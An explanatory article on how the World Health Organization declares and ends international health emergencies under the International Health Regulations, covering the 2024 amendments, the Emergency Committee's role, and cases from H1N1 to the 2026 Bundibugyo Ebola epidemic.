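# How the World Health Organization declares international health emergencies over

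## What an international health emergency is and what ends with it

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), or international health emergency in plainer terms, is a legal status for an outbreak or other health threat that could spread from one country to others. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, grants and withdraws this status. Between 2009 and November 2026, WHO declared nine of these emergencies and ended seven. The two still open were for polio, declared in 2014, and for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, declared in May 2026.

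The rules are in the International Health Regulations (the Regulations). They began as sanitary rules in 1951, which WHO's member countries rewrote in 2005 after the 2003 SARS outbreak exposed their weaknesses. The Regulations work much like a treaty, except that no country has to ratify them. An amendment adopted by the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, takes effect for every country that does not object before a deadline. The Regulations now bind 197 countries, called States Parties. Each must watch for dangerous disease events on its territory and notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing one that might amount to an international emergency.

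### The definition and the people who apply it

An event must meet three conditions to be an international health emergency. It must be extraordinary, pose a public health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The current wording of these conditions is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). "Disease" here means any illness that could significantly harm people, whatever its source, so a chemical or radioactive release could in principle qualify, although all nine emergencies so far have involved a virus.

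WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement that opened the current Ebola emergency, applies the conditions for an international emergency one at a time. By 16 May, the Congolese province of Ituri had eight laboratory-confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus, a relatively rare cause of Ebola disease, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than had been counted, and this virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, so the event counted as extraordinary. The disease had already spread internationally, as two travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, the capital of Uganda. Coordination was needed to find out how far the virus had gone and to respond on both sides of the border.

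The definition sets no threshold of cases or deaths. A disease that kills many people every year can fall outside it, because a steady toll is not extraordinary. An event must meet all three conditions, and the legal test for ending an emergency is that the event no longer meets them, so an emergency can end while the disease continues.

The decision to open or end one belongs to the Director-General, the elected head of WHO. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who generally goes by Tedros, has taken every such decision since 2019. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises him. For each event the Director-General picks the members from a standing roster, and at least one should be a nominee of the affected country. The committee elects its own chair, hears the affected country and sends the Director-General its views, which he is free to reject. (In the Ebola case of 2026 he declared the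 emergency before the committee had met.)

The committee on H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, met nine times between April 2009 and August 2010, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. The one on Ebola in West Africa also met nine times, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*. WHO's list of past committees includes three that did not lead to a declaration, one on MERS (a severe respiratory disease), one on yellow fever and one on Ebola in the Congolese province of Équateur.

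During an emergency the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which advise countries on measures such as screening travellers or isolating patients. They lapse after three months unless he extends them.

The 2024 amendments, which entered into force for most countries on 19 September 2025, added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. It applies only to communicable diseases that meet four conditions. The disease must have spread widely to and within several countries, exceed what their health systems can handle, and cause substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk is enough to meet any of these three conditions. The disease must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies. The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, described the new level as "a higher level of alarm"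 on top of the existing status (PAHO (2024)), so a pandemic emergency is always an international health emergency as well. Tedros judged in May 2026 that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify, and he has not yet declared a pandemic emergency for any other event. Eleven countries, including the United States, initially rejected the amendments, seven of them only because their parliaments had not yet approved the text.

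### Nine declarations since 2009

The table below gives WHO's dates for each declaration and closing. The last column counts the days from declaration to closing, or to 18 November 2026 for the two emergencies still open then.

| Emergency | Opened | Closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 472 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | open | 4,580 |
| West African Ebola | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 599 |
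| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 291 |
| Kivu Ebola (DR Congo) | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 345 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 1,191 |
| Mpox (2022) | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 292 |
| Mpox (2024) | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 387 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 17 May 2026 | open | 185 |

Five of the seven closed emergencies lasted between nine and sixteen months. The Director-General opened and closed the shortest, Zika, within one calendar year, and its committee met five times, according to WHO's *IHR Emergency Committees*. COVID-19 took more than three years. The polio emergency has been open for longer than the other eight put together. Emergencies can also overlap, as polio, COVID-19 and mpox did in the winter of 2022–23.

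### What the status does in practice

The status works as an alarm and does not let WHO close a border, order a quarantine or send a team into a country that refuses it. PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019) reported that when Tedros declared the Kivu Ebola epidemic an emergency, almost a year into the response, he said it was "time for the world to take notice" and asked others to carry more of the burden.

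Emergency declarations are meant partly to raise money, but the money does not reliably arrive. In November 2026, six months into the Bundibugyo emergency, Tedros kept it open and called on governments and partners to raise the resources for the coming months. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reported his appeal along with funding shortages and medical staff who had reportedly gone unpaid since August, some of whom had gone on strike. Tedros had said in 2019 that a declaration would be the wrong way to raise money for an epidemic.

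The status also gives WHO an occasion to argue against travel bans. "No country should close its borders or place any restrictions on travel and trade," WHO advised in May 2026. It reasoned that closures push people and goods towards unmonitored informal crossings, hurt local economies and slow the response. WHO did advise some narrower limits, saying that confirmed patients should not travel until they have tested negative twice, at least 48 hours apart, that people exposed to the virus should not travel internationally for 21 days, and that affected countries should screen departing passengers for fever. In November, WHO updated its recommendations, again aiming to avoid unnecessary interference with flights, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

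The Regulations are legally binding, but the recommendations made under them are by definition "non-binding advice", so governments can ignore them. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* emphasises that the 2024 amendments did not change this, and adds that national sovereignty is unaffected. A country may go further than WHO recommends. If its extra measures turn travellers or goods away, or delay them for more than 24 hours, it must give WHO its health reasons within 48 hours of acting and review the measures within three months. WHO may ask the country to reconsider, but there is no penalty if it declines.

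The Independent Panel, a group of outside reviewers whom WHO asked to examine the response to COVID-19, called the emergency status the loudest alarm that WHO had the authority to sound, and found that many countries had essentially not acted on it (Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB*). A declaration can also harm the economy of the country at the centre of an outbreak, because others may cut trade and travel whatever WHO advises. Fear for Congo's economy was one reason Ebola was not declared an emergency in June 2019. The risk of economic harm is also a reason to care about when an emergency ends.

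### Four endings that are easy to confuse

An outbreak can end without an international emergency ending. In 2026 hantavirus, which can cause severe disease in people, infected passengers on the cruise ship MV Hondius. On 2 July Tedros announced that WHO considered the outbreak over. The last person on the list of contacts had finished quarantine and tested negative, and no new case had appeared since 25 May. Çakırtekin (2026), reporting for the Anadolu news agency, gives the final count as 13 cases, three of them fatal, with more than 650 contacts under monitoring in 33 countries and territories. The announcement did not end an international emergency, because WHO had never declared one. The Ebola epidemic in Congo, which Tedros discussed at the same briefing, did have that status and was growing by an average of 38 confirmed cases a day.

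A country's outbreak can end while the international emergency continues. By mid-November 2026 Kenya and Nigeria, which the Bundibugyo virus had also reached, had begun a 42-day countdown towards declaring their outbreaks over. That is twice as long as WHO wants exposed people monitored. Congo had by then confirmed 11,613 cases, 5,678 of them fatal, and the virus was still spreading in 48 health zones. On 18 November, a day after the committee's third meeting, Tedros kept the emergency in place. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports both the countdowns and his decision.

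Declaring a pandemic over is a judgement about how widely and in what way the disease is circulating. With H1N1, the pandemic and the emergency happened to end on the same day. On 10 August 2010 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, terminated the emergency. She also said that the virus had "largely run its course" and that the world had entered a "post-pandemic" phase of ordinary seasonal flu, as PAHO's *WHO Declares H1N1 Pandemic Over, Urges Continued Influenza Vigilance* (2010) reported.

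Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023 but said in the same press conference that the disease was still a global health threat. He said it had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week, counting only the deaths WHO knew about. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that the emergency had ended but the pandemic had not.

Temporary recommendations can outlast an emergency because the Director-General may issue new ones when it ends, to prevent a recurrence or detect it early. The COVID-19 emergency ended on 5 May 2023, but recommendations remained valid until 4 August, according to WHO's *Review Committee regarding Standing Recommendations for COVID-19*. The first mpox emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and recommendations remained valid until 10 August (WHO's *IHR Review Committee regarding Standing Recommendations for mpox*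 (2023)). Tedros had also issued new recommendations when he ended the Kivu Ebola emergency in June 2020, as WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* shows. Recommendations can also begin later than the emergency. In 2024 he declared the second mpox emergency on 14 August and issued the recommendations five days later (WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*).

An emergency ends only when the Director-General formally decides that the event no longer meets the definition. This decision, called termination, can have little immediate effect. After the H1N1 emergency ended, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told CIDRAP that its only change would be to stop sending WHO weekly reports of flu activity. The United States had already ended its national emergency under its own law on 23 June, seven weeks earlier. In 2023 some countries worried that when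 the COVID-19 emergency ended they would lose access to vaccines and tests that WHO had cleared through its emergency procedure. WHO replied that products it had already cleared should remain available as long as manufacturers kept making them.

Ending an emergency may have somewhat greater drawbacks under the amended Regulations. WHO now has an explicit duty during an emergency to work for timely and fair access to vaccines, medicines and tests, which includes assessing what countries need and helping them spread production more widely. As the text is worded, that duty would end with the emergency. Critics of the new article say WHO's staff were already doing most of this work. If so, the practical loss would be small.

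## The legal steps for ending an emergency

Only a few paragraphs of the Regulations deal with ending an international health emergency. Article 12 covers the Director-General's judgement that an emergency is over, Articles 48 and 49 cover the Emergency Committee and the procedure for deciding, and Article 15 covers temporary recommendations. Paragraph numbers below refer to the consolidated text, which includes the 2024 amendments. By November 2026 no Director-General had used that text to end an emergency. Tedros had closed the second mpox emergency two weeks before the text took effect, and the polio and Bundibugyo emergencies were still open.

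### How the Director-General reaches a view

Under Article 12(5), the Director-General must consult the countries where the emergency has occurred before he concludes that it has ended. He must also consider four matters, which the World Health Assembly carried over from the list for opening an emergency in Article 12(4):

- information from the affected countries
- the advice of the Emergency Committee
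- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information
- an assessment of the risk to human health, the risk of international spread and the risk of interference with international traffic

When declaring an emergency, the Director-General must also consider the decision instrument in Annex 2, a flow chart that national officials use to decide whether to notify WHO of an event. They use it to assess whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of restrictions on travel and trade. The chart is meant for the first hours of an event, which is probably why the Director-General does not have to consider it when ending an emergency.

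The Regulations do not rank the four matters or set numerical thresholds for them, such as a maximum number of cases or a minimum period without a case. By contrast, Kenya and Nigeria had to complete a 42-day countdown before declaring their own Ebola outbreaks over. The risk to international traffic could be a reason either to continue an emergency or to end it. Ongoing travel bans may suggest that the emergency continues, but if governments keep them mainly because it has not been declared over, they are a reason to end it.

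The steps are slightly circular. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice before concluding that the emergency has ended, and must then decide under Article 49, the procedure for consulting the committee. One meeting could presumably satisfy both requirements.

### The opening definition in reverse

Under Article 12(5) of the Regulations, an emergency ends when it "no longer meets the relevant definition in Article 1", the same definition the Director-General uses to declare one. Before 2024, Article 12(5) did not define when an emergency had ended. The Director-General consulted the affected country and, if he considered that the emergency had ended, took a decision.

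Because both decisions use the same definition, the Director-General must find that an event meets all three conditions to declare an emergency, but can end it after finding that any one of them no longer holds. A virus may still be crossing borders in large numbers, but if each country can manage it alone, the event no longer meets the condition about a coordinated response and the emergency can end.

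In practice the test is less lenient than it sounds, because its conditions are about possibilities. The risk of international spread can remain after spread has stopped. The event need only "potentially" require coordination, and that is hard to rule out for a dangerous virus. A cautious Director-General could therefore keep an emergency open long after the worst had passed. One who wanted to close it could say that the event was no longer extraordinary, since almost any event becomes ordinary if it lasts long enough. The wording supports either decision on the same facts, so much depends on the Director-General's judgement and the advice he gets.

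The Regulations set the same threshold for declaring an emergency and for ending one. If an event falls just short of the definition, the Director-General should end the emergency, and if it gets slightly worse the following month, he should declare a new one. In practice he can wait until he is confident that the improvement will last, although the Regulations do not specify how long.

When the Assembly adopted the amendments, it asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for deciding whether an event is an international emergency, and to review it regularly with member countries. The request covers only the decision to declare an emergency, but a risk assessment is also one of the four matters to consider when ending one, so the same approach could help with both decisions.

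### The committee and the affected countries

Under Article 48(1), the Emergency Committee gives its views on ending an emergency "at the request of the Director-General". The committee therefore cannot formally put the question on its own agenda. Article 49 then sets out how a meeting works:

1. The Director-General selects the experts and convenes them, in person or remotely (49(1)).
2. He gives them the agenda, the relevant information, including what the affected countries have supplied, and any temporary recommendation he proposes to issue (49(2)).
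3. The members elect a chair (49(3)).
4. The affected countries present their views, at the Director-General's invitation (49(4)).
5. The committee prepares a brief summary report, and its views go to the Director-General (49(3) and 49(5)).

The Director-General must give an affected country as much notice of the meeting as necessary, but the country cannot ask for a postponement to prepare its case. China, Thailand, Japan and South Korea all briefed the committee when it met in January 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 emergency (WHO, 2020, fact sheet). They would have the same right to brief it at a meeting about ending an emergency.

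In slides on how it ran the first mpox committee, WHO (2023) explained that members received their papers by email from a generic address and through a shared online folder. The committee had met only on Zoom since COVID-19, and by teleconference before that.

Under Article 49(7), countries where the event has occurred can also propose that the Director-General end the emergency, the temporary recommendations, or both, and can make their case to the committee. A country might want only the recommendations to end if it was struggling to screen every departing passenger. The wording "has occurred" includes countries whose own outbreaks are over. In the Bundibugyo epidemic, Congo, Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria could all propose an ending. A country that has had no cases but has lost trade or tourism does not have this right, although it can still write to the Director-General.

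The right to propose ending an emergency is fairly weak. The Regulations set no deadline for the Director-General to answer a proposal and do not expressly require him to convene the Emergency Committee in response.

### The decision and the announcement

Once he has the committee's views, the Director-General "shall make the final determination" under Article 49(5). If he goes against the committee, the Regulations do not require him to explain why.

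The Director-General must then tell all States Parties that the emergency has ended, send them the committee's views and the names of its members (Article 49(6)), and afterwards make the information public. The 2024 amendments added the requirements to name the members and supply supporting evidence. As worded, however, the evidence requirement applies to the temporary recommendations, so a Director-General who ended an emergency without issuing new ones could argue that he had to publish only the committee's views and his decision.

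Ending the emergency and ending the recommendations are separate decisions, and the Director-General must consider different things for each. Under Article 17, before ending a recommendation, he must consider the views of the countries directly concerned, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and whether a less restrictive measure would give the same protection. Since 2024, he must also consider whether countries can get the vaccines, medicines and tests they need. He does not have to consider this access when ending the emergency itself, so in principle he can end an emergency while many countries still lack vaccines.

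### Time limits on temporary recommendations

Under Article 15(3), temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, which he can do by up to three months at a time. He can also end them earlier. The Regulations set no time limit on the emergency itself, so if he took no action, it would stay open indefinitely after the recommendations lapsed.

The three-month limit on recommendations is the closest thing in the Regulations to a compulsory review. To keep recommendations in force, the Director-General has to follow Article 49 again, which means going back to the committee. This gives him a regular opportunity to consider whether the emergency should continue, although he is not required to do so.

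The number of extensions is also limited, because temporary recommendations "may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly" after the Director-General declares the emergency. The 2024 amendments kept this rule and applied it to pandemic emergencies too. The Assembly normally meets in May, so recommendations can last almost two years if the emergency is declared in June, but only about thirteen months if it is declared in April.

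Tedros declared the second mpox emergency in August 2024, so the limit would have fallen at the May 2026 Assembly, but he ended the emergency well before then. The limit for H1N1, declared an emergency in April 2009, fell in May 2010, almost three months before that emergency ended. The limit for polio fell in May 2015, and that emergency has remained open for more than eleven years since.

WHO has not treated the limit in Article 15(3) as absolute. The second Assembly after the COVID-19 declaration met in May 2021, yet temporary recommendations on COVID-19 were in force until August 2023. This is consistent with the article if each later set of recommendations counts as new, so that none "continues" past the limit. On a stricter reading, the later recommendations had no proper legal basis. I think the question matters little in practice because the recommendations are only advice, but a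 limit that WHO can avoid by reissuing the same advice does little to force a decision.

Any new recommendations that the Director-General issues when he ends an emergency must be aimed at "preventing or promptly detecting its recurrence" (15(1)), for example by asking countries to keep testing for the disease and reporting cases. On a strict reading, the second-Assembly limit applies here too, so he could not issue them after an emergency that had lasted several years. The alternative is standing recommendations, which suit long-term risks and go through a different committee.

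### How ending differs from opening

The table sets out the steps for opening and ending an emergency, with the relevant paragraphs of the Regulations.

| Step | Opening | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Consult affected countries | Compulsory, with 48 hours to agree (12(2), 12(3)) | Compulsory, with no time limit (12(5)) |
| Consult the committee | Compulsory on recommendations, and on the declaration if an affected country disagrees (12(2), 12(3)) | Compulsory (12(5), 49) |
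| Use the Annex 2 flow chart | Compulsory (12(4)) | Not required |
| Issue temporary recommendations | Compulsory (15(1)) | Optional (15(1)) |
| Final decision | Director-General (49(5)) | Director-General (49(5)) |
| Inform all States Parties | Compulsory (49(6)) | Compulsory (49(6)) |

Declaring an emergency differs from ending one mainly in the committee's role. Article 12(2) gave Tedros some support for declaring the Bundibugyo emergency in May 2026 before the committee had met. If the Director-General and the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, that paragraph requires him to ask the committee about temporary recommendations, and does not mention asking it about the declaration. However, Article 12(4) includes the committee's advice among the things he must consider when deciding whether an event is an emergency, so a critic could argue that the committee should always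 meet first.

There is no similar shortcut for ending an emergency. Even if every affected country agrees that it is over, the Director-General has to follow the Article 49 procedure and hear from the committee. Declaring an emergency can therefore be faster than ending one. This seems right, because a week's delay in warning the world about Ebola could lead to many deaths, whereas a week's delay in ending an emergency usually does much less harm.

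The rules for affected countries also differ between declaring an emergency and ending one. If the Director-General and an affected country do not reach a consensus on declaring an emergency within 48 hours, the matter goes to the committee, and he then decides. Before ending an emergency, he must consult the affected countries, but the Regulations do not cover what happens if they object. Since Article 49 gives him the final word, an affected country can neither block an ending nor force one.

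### No appeal and little outside review

No country can appeal against the Director-General's decision to end an emergency, or failure to end one. The closest alternative is the dispute process in Article 56. Countries that disagree about how to interpret or apply the Regulations should negotiate, and they may refer the dispute to the Director-General or agree to arbitration. A country that has a dispute with WHO itself must take it to the World Health Assembly (56(5)). A country could probably use this route to argue that the Director-General had misapplied the definition of an emergency. But the Assembly meets once a year, and the Regulations do not expressly give it the power to reopen or close an emergency.

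The Holy See was uneasy about this route. It is bound by the Regulations but is not a member of WHO, so it has no vote in the Assembly. When it accepted the 2024 amendments, it made a reservation so that any dispute it had with WHO about them would not go to the Assembly.

Private parties are in an even weaker position. An airline or hotel owner who lost money because an emergency lasted too long has no remedy under the Regulations. When the United States accepted the 2005 text, it recorded its understanding that the Regulations create no rights that private parties can enforce in court.

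Other bodies review the system in general. A Review Committee, separate from the Emergency Committee, advises on amendments, standing recommendations and any question the Director-General refers to it about how the Regulations work. The 2024 amendments also created a committee of all States Parties to support implementation, but its role is only "facilitative and consultative". The Assembly plans to review how the amended Regulations are working at its eightieth session, due in 2027. Any of these bodies could criticise a past ending, which might influence the next one, but none can overturn a decision.

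### What the 2024 amendments changed

The most important change the amendments made to ending an emergency was linking the decision to the definition. They also added the list of matters to consider and clarified that the Director-General must consult all the affected countries when there are several. A careful Director-General would mostly have done these things anyway. The main practical value of the changes may be that critics can now say that a Director-General who ends an emergency while the event plainly still meets the definition is breaking a written rule.

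Most of the amendments dealt with other things, especially money and access to medical products. Supporters of the Regulations had long argued that poorer countries needed a funding mechanism to help them comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, and the 2024 text includes one.

Two proposals that failed would have mattered more for endings. One would have made WHO's recommendations binding. The Review Committee opposed it, suggesting that recommendations may work better in an emergency if they are not mandatory (WHO, 2023). If it had passed, ending an emergency would have lifted legal obligations in almost every country, and governments would have had much stronger reasons to fight over the timing. The other proposal would have created an "early action alert", a level below an international emergency. Its supporters wanted it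 for events that were getting worse, but the Director-General could also have used it as a halfway stage for events that were getting better. Without it, he has to choose between keeping the full emergency and ending it.

The amendments created a higher level, the pandemic emergency, which ends under Article 12(5) when it no longer meets the "relevant definition". I take this to mean that the Director-General can downgrade an event to an ordinary international emergency if it still meets the lower definition, though the text does not describe that step. Suppose a new flu virus had spread to dozens of countries and overwhelmed their hospitals. If the hospitals recovered and were no longer at high risk of being overwhelmed, the event would no longer meet one of the four conditions for a pandemic emergency, and the higher level could end while the ordinary emergency continued. If the event stopped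 meeting the ordinary definition, both levels would have to end, because a pandemic emergency is by definition an international emergency.

Stepping down from the higher level may be slow, because a high risk is enough to satisfy three of the four conditions. Even if hospitals were coping, the Director-General would have to be satisfied that they were not at high risk of being overwhelmed again, which is hard to judge between waves of infection. The decision could also affect obligations under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in 2025. That treaty has no procedure of its own for declaring emergencies and relies on the one in Article 12.

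### Who is bound by the new text

According to WHO, the amended text took effect for 182 of the 196 countries that were then parties. Eleven others had rejected the 2024 amendments. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections, while Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines were waiting for domestic approval. The remaining three, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the timetable for future changes, so the 2024 amendments were due to take effect for them a year later, on 19 September 2026, unless they objected first.

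A country that rejects an amendment keeps the old wording (Article 61), and it can withdraw its rejection at any time (Article 63). Having two versions in force makes little difference to ending an ordinary emergency, because the Director-General takes one decision for the whole world and must consult the affected countries and follow Article 49 under both versions. It could matter more for a pandemic emergency, because the countries that rejected the amendments have not accepted this level of emergency. They would still be bound by the rules on ordinary emergencies, which also apply to a pandemic emergency.

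The United States has also left WHO, a year after President Trump gave notice in January 2025. Argentina's government announced in February 2025 that it would leave too. The Regulations have no clause on what happens when a party leaves WHO. Article 64 lets countries outside WHO join the Regulations, and withdraw from them with six months' notice, but it was written for countries that were never members. Whether or not it remains a party to the Regulations, a country that leaves WHO gives up its vote in the Assembly, which elects the Director-General and is the only body that can hear a dispute with WHO about when an emergency should end.

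## Who advises, who decides and what happens when they disagree

The Director-General makes the final decision. How much the Emergency Committee can check him depends on how independent its members are and how easily he can ignore their advice.

### Who sits on the committee

The Director-General appoints the experts on the roster, including one at the request of each State Party, according to WHO's *IHR Expert Roster*. He can also draw on WHO's other advisory panels. The roster covers fields such as disease control, virology, vaccine development and epidemiology (WHO, *Emergencies*). Under WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, panel members receive travel costs and a daily allowance but no pay. The Director-General decides how many experts to invite to a meeting, when to hold it and how long it lasts.

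Villarreal (2022) fairly describes the committee as "handpicked". A Director-General who wanted a particular answer could choose people likely to give it. If Tedros tried this with mpox in 2022, he failed, because most members twice opposed the declaration he eventually made.

Jee (2020), a member of the COVID-19 committee, wrote about it in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. The committee had 15 experts from 13 countries, and Senegal was the only African country among them. Five of the experts came from China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand, the four countries that briefed the committee in January 2020. WHO can also add advisers, who join the discussion, and the 2022 mpox committee had 10 of them alongside its 16 members.

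The affected country's nominee sits on the committee as an individual expert. Pielke notes in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* that WHO's guidelines bar committee members from requesting or receiving instructions from any government, but he worries that national interests may have influenced the COVID-19 committee. The rule is hard to enforce because many suitable experts work for governments. WHO's list of H1N1 committee members includes the head of the influenza division at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an official at Chile's health ministry and a counsellor at Senegal's embassy in Paris.

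One nominee also cannot speak for every affected country when a disease has reached dozens. Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Nigeria briefed the mpox committee in July 2022, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had briefed it in June, did not.

### The H1N1 conflict-of-interest dispute

At the July 2022 meeting, a WHO ethics officer reminded members to disclose any personal, professional, financial, intellectual or commercial interest that might create a conflict. WHO then asked each person present and found no conflicts. It reassesses conflicts for every meeting.

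WHO was much less open in 2009, when it kept the names of the H1N1 committee members secret until the emergency was over. Many governments had advance vaccine contracts that a pandemic declaration would activate. Critics alleged that advisers with ties to the manufacturers had influenced WHO's decisions, but outsiders could not check this while the names were secret. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe raised the same concern in June 2010.

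According to the list WHO eventually published, five of the 14 members and the committee's only adviser had declared interests. Arnold Monto, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, had consulted for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, for less than $10,000 each, and Sanofi Pasteur had given his research unit a grant for a vaccine trial. Two British members worked at public institutes that did contract research for vaccine makers. Neil Ferguson, the adviser, had consulted for three drug companies until 2007. Another member advised the airlines' trade association, and airlines tend to lose money when governments react to an outbreak. WHO concluded that none of these interests justified excluding anyone, and said that the members had known about them at the time.

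A Review Committee reported on the affair in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance but criticised WHO for keeping the names secret and managing conflicts of interest poorly. I think this was about right. The payments were small, and barring advisers with industry links would have excluded several leading flu experts. But the interests were serious enough that governments spending heavily on vaccines should have known about them at the time.

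WHO now publishes the members' names on its website, and the committee's statements have regularly covered conflicts of interest since COVID-19.

### How the committee reaches a view

The committee does not formally vote. Tedros explained at a press conference on mpox that the members go round the table to see where the majority lies (WHO, 2022). A vote would imply that they were making the decision, he said, when their job is to advise him.

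WHO uses the word "consensus" loosely. In June 2022, 11 committee members opposed declaring mpox an emergency and three supported it. WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) mentions that "a few Members" disagreed, but describes the advice as a consensus. In July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it, and WHO reported no consensus. Neither report gives the numbers, which Tedros disclosed to journalists.

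Jee wrote in 2020 that WHO had not declared an emergency for COVID-19 at the first meeting because a declaration required consensus among the committee's members. The Regulations contain no such rule, and Tedros declared an emergency without consensus in 2022.

The members depend heavily on WHO staff. At the July 2022 meeting, the staff presented the case numbers and their assessment of the risk, and they had already drafted recommendations in case Tedros declared an emergency. Five countries then briefed the committee and answered questions, after which the members deliberated in closed session. They must keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders rely on the published report. The July 2022 report is unusually informative because it includes the arguments on both sides, though it does not attribute them to anyone.

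The Congressional Research Service interprets the duty added in 2024 to send countries supporting evidence as also applying when an emergency is declared over. This interpretation is broader than the wording.

### Ebola in 2019 and "no added benefit"

On 12 April 2019 the committee advised Tedros against declaring the Kivu Ebola epidemic an emergency, and he agreed. There had been about 1,200 cases since the previous August. The committee was deeply concerned about rising transmission and saw a very high risk of regional spread, but concluded that there was "no added benefit to declaring a PHEIC at this stage" (WHO's statement of that day). Robert Steffen, who chaired the meeting, explained at the press conference that the disease had not crossed a border in many months and that WHO and its partners were already doing excellent work (CIDRAP, *WHO experts*).

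His first reason bears on the definition, although the definition requires only a risk of international spread. His second does not, because the definition is about the event and the committee was asking what a declaration would achieve. An epidemic that international teams are already fighting clearly requires international coordination, so the second reason fits the definition only on the strained reading that an event needs a coordinated response when the existing one is inadequate, and not otherwise.

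Ebola reached Uganda in June. The committee accepted that the epidemic was extraordinary and had spread internationally, but advised against a declaration. It changed its advice on 17 July, after a case in Goma, a Congolese city of about two million people. The committee again considered the benefits of a declaration, and this time one argument in favour was that the world was not paying enough attention to the epidemic.

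It is sensible for committee members to consider the benefits of declaring an emergency, and they could hardly avoid doing so. But if the benefits count when declaring an emergency, they also count when ending one. A committee could advise keeping an emergency open long after the event has stopped meeting the definition, because the status attracts money and attention, or closing one that still meets the definition, because the status no longer helps.

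### Mpox in 2022

When the mpox committee advised against declaring an emergency in June 2022, it listed developments that should prompt it to reconsider, such as faster growth in cases, spread to more countries or more severe illness. By its second meeting, on 21 July, two of its nine considerations had changed significantly. More countries had reported their first cases, and cases had risen in some West and Central African countries.

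Members in favour of a declaration said that the outbreak met all three conditions, that cases were rising and that nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading. Some also saw a moral duty to act, because the community most affected outside Africa, men who have sex with men, was also the first known to be affected by HIV.

Members who opposed a declaration noted that the illness was usually mild, that cases were levelling off or falling in some countries and that measures aimed at the most affected group could still stop the outbreak. They feared that it would increase stigma, particularly where homosexuality is a crime. They also pointed out that WHO's risk assessment had not changed since June, so the majority opposed Tedros partly on the basis of his own staff's work.

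He declared the emergency on 23 July and went through each matter he had to consider. He reported more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, up from 3,040 in 47 countries a month earlier. He said that because the committee was split nine to six, he had to act as a "tie-breaker".

Mike Ryan, then head of WHO's emergencies programme, denied that Tedros had gone against the committee, because it had not reached a consensus. This is correct on paper, but members had split nine to six against declaring an emergency. Clare Wenham, a global health expert at the London School of Economics, called the declaration "big, unprecedented decision-making by the director general" in a news report that the European AIDS Treatment Group republished (*WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, 2022).

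### Ebola in 2026

Tedros declared the Bundibugyo emergency on Sunday 17 May 2026, after consulting the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. The committee met that Tuesday and agreed with him. He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee, as he noted in his remarks the next day (WHO (2026)).

Tedros probably saved about two days by acting before the committee met. In 2009 the H1N1 committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of WHO's decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The virus Tedros was responding to had probably been circulating for a couple of months before anyone detected it, so two days may not have mattered much, although he could not have known that.

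A committee that meets after the announcement is in a poor position to object. If this one had disagreed, Tedros would have had to withdraw a worldwide alarm within days or keep it in place against expert advice. Anderson (2026), reporting for Health Policy Watch, quoted the chair, Lucille Blumberg, as saying that the committee's prime aim was "to support the decision" and decide whether the event was an emergency, which are two different jobs. The evidence in this case was strong, with almost 600 suspected cases and no approved vaccine, so the committee would very likely have given the same advice beforehand.

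### Disagreement about endings

No Director-General appears to have gone against the committee's advice on whether to end an emergency. The committee supported ending the H1N1 and COVID-19 emergencies and the first mpox emergency. In August 2026 it advised keeping the Bundibugyo emergency open, and Tedros agreed (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)).

This agreement is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than it seems. The Director-General decides when to ask the committee about ending an emergency, and his staff supply much of the evidence, so he can wait until he expects the committee to agree with him. He also has less reason to overrule the committee on ending an emergency than on declaring one. When he declared the mpox emergency in July 2022, he could argue that waiting would let the disease spread. If he ended an emergency against the committee's advice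 and the disease came back, he would be blamed.

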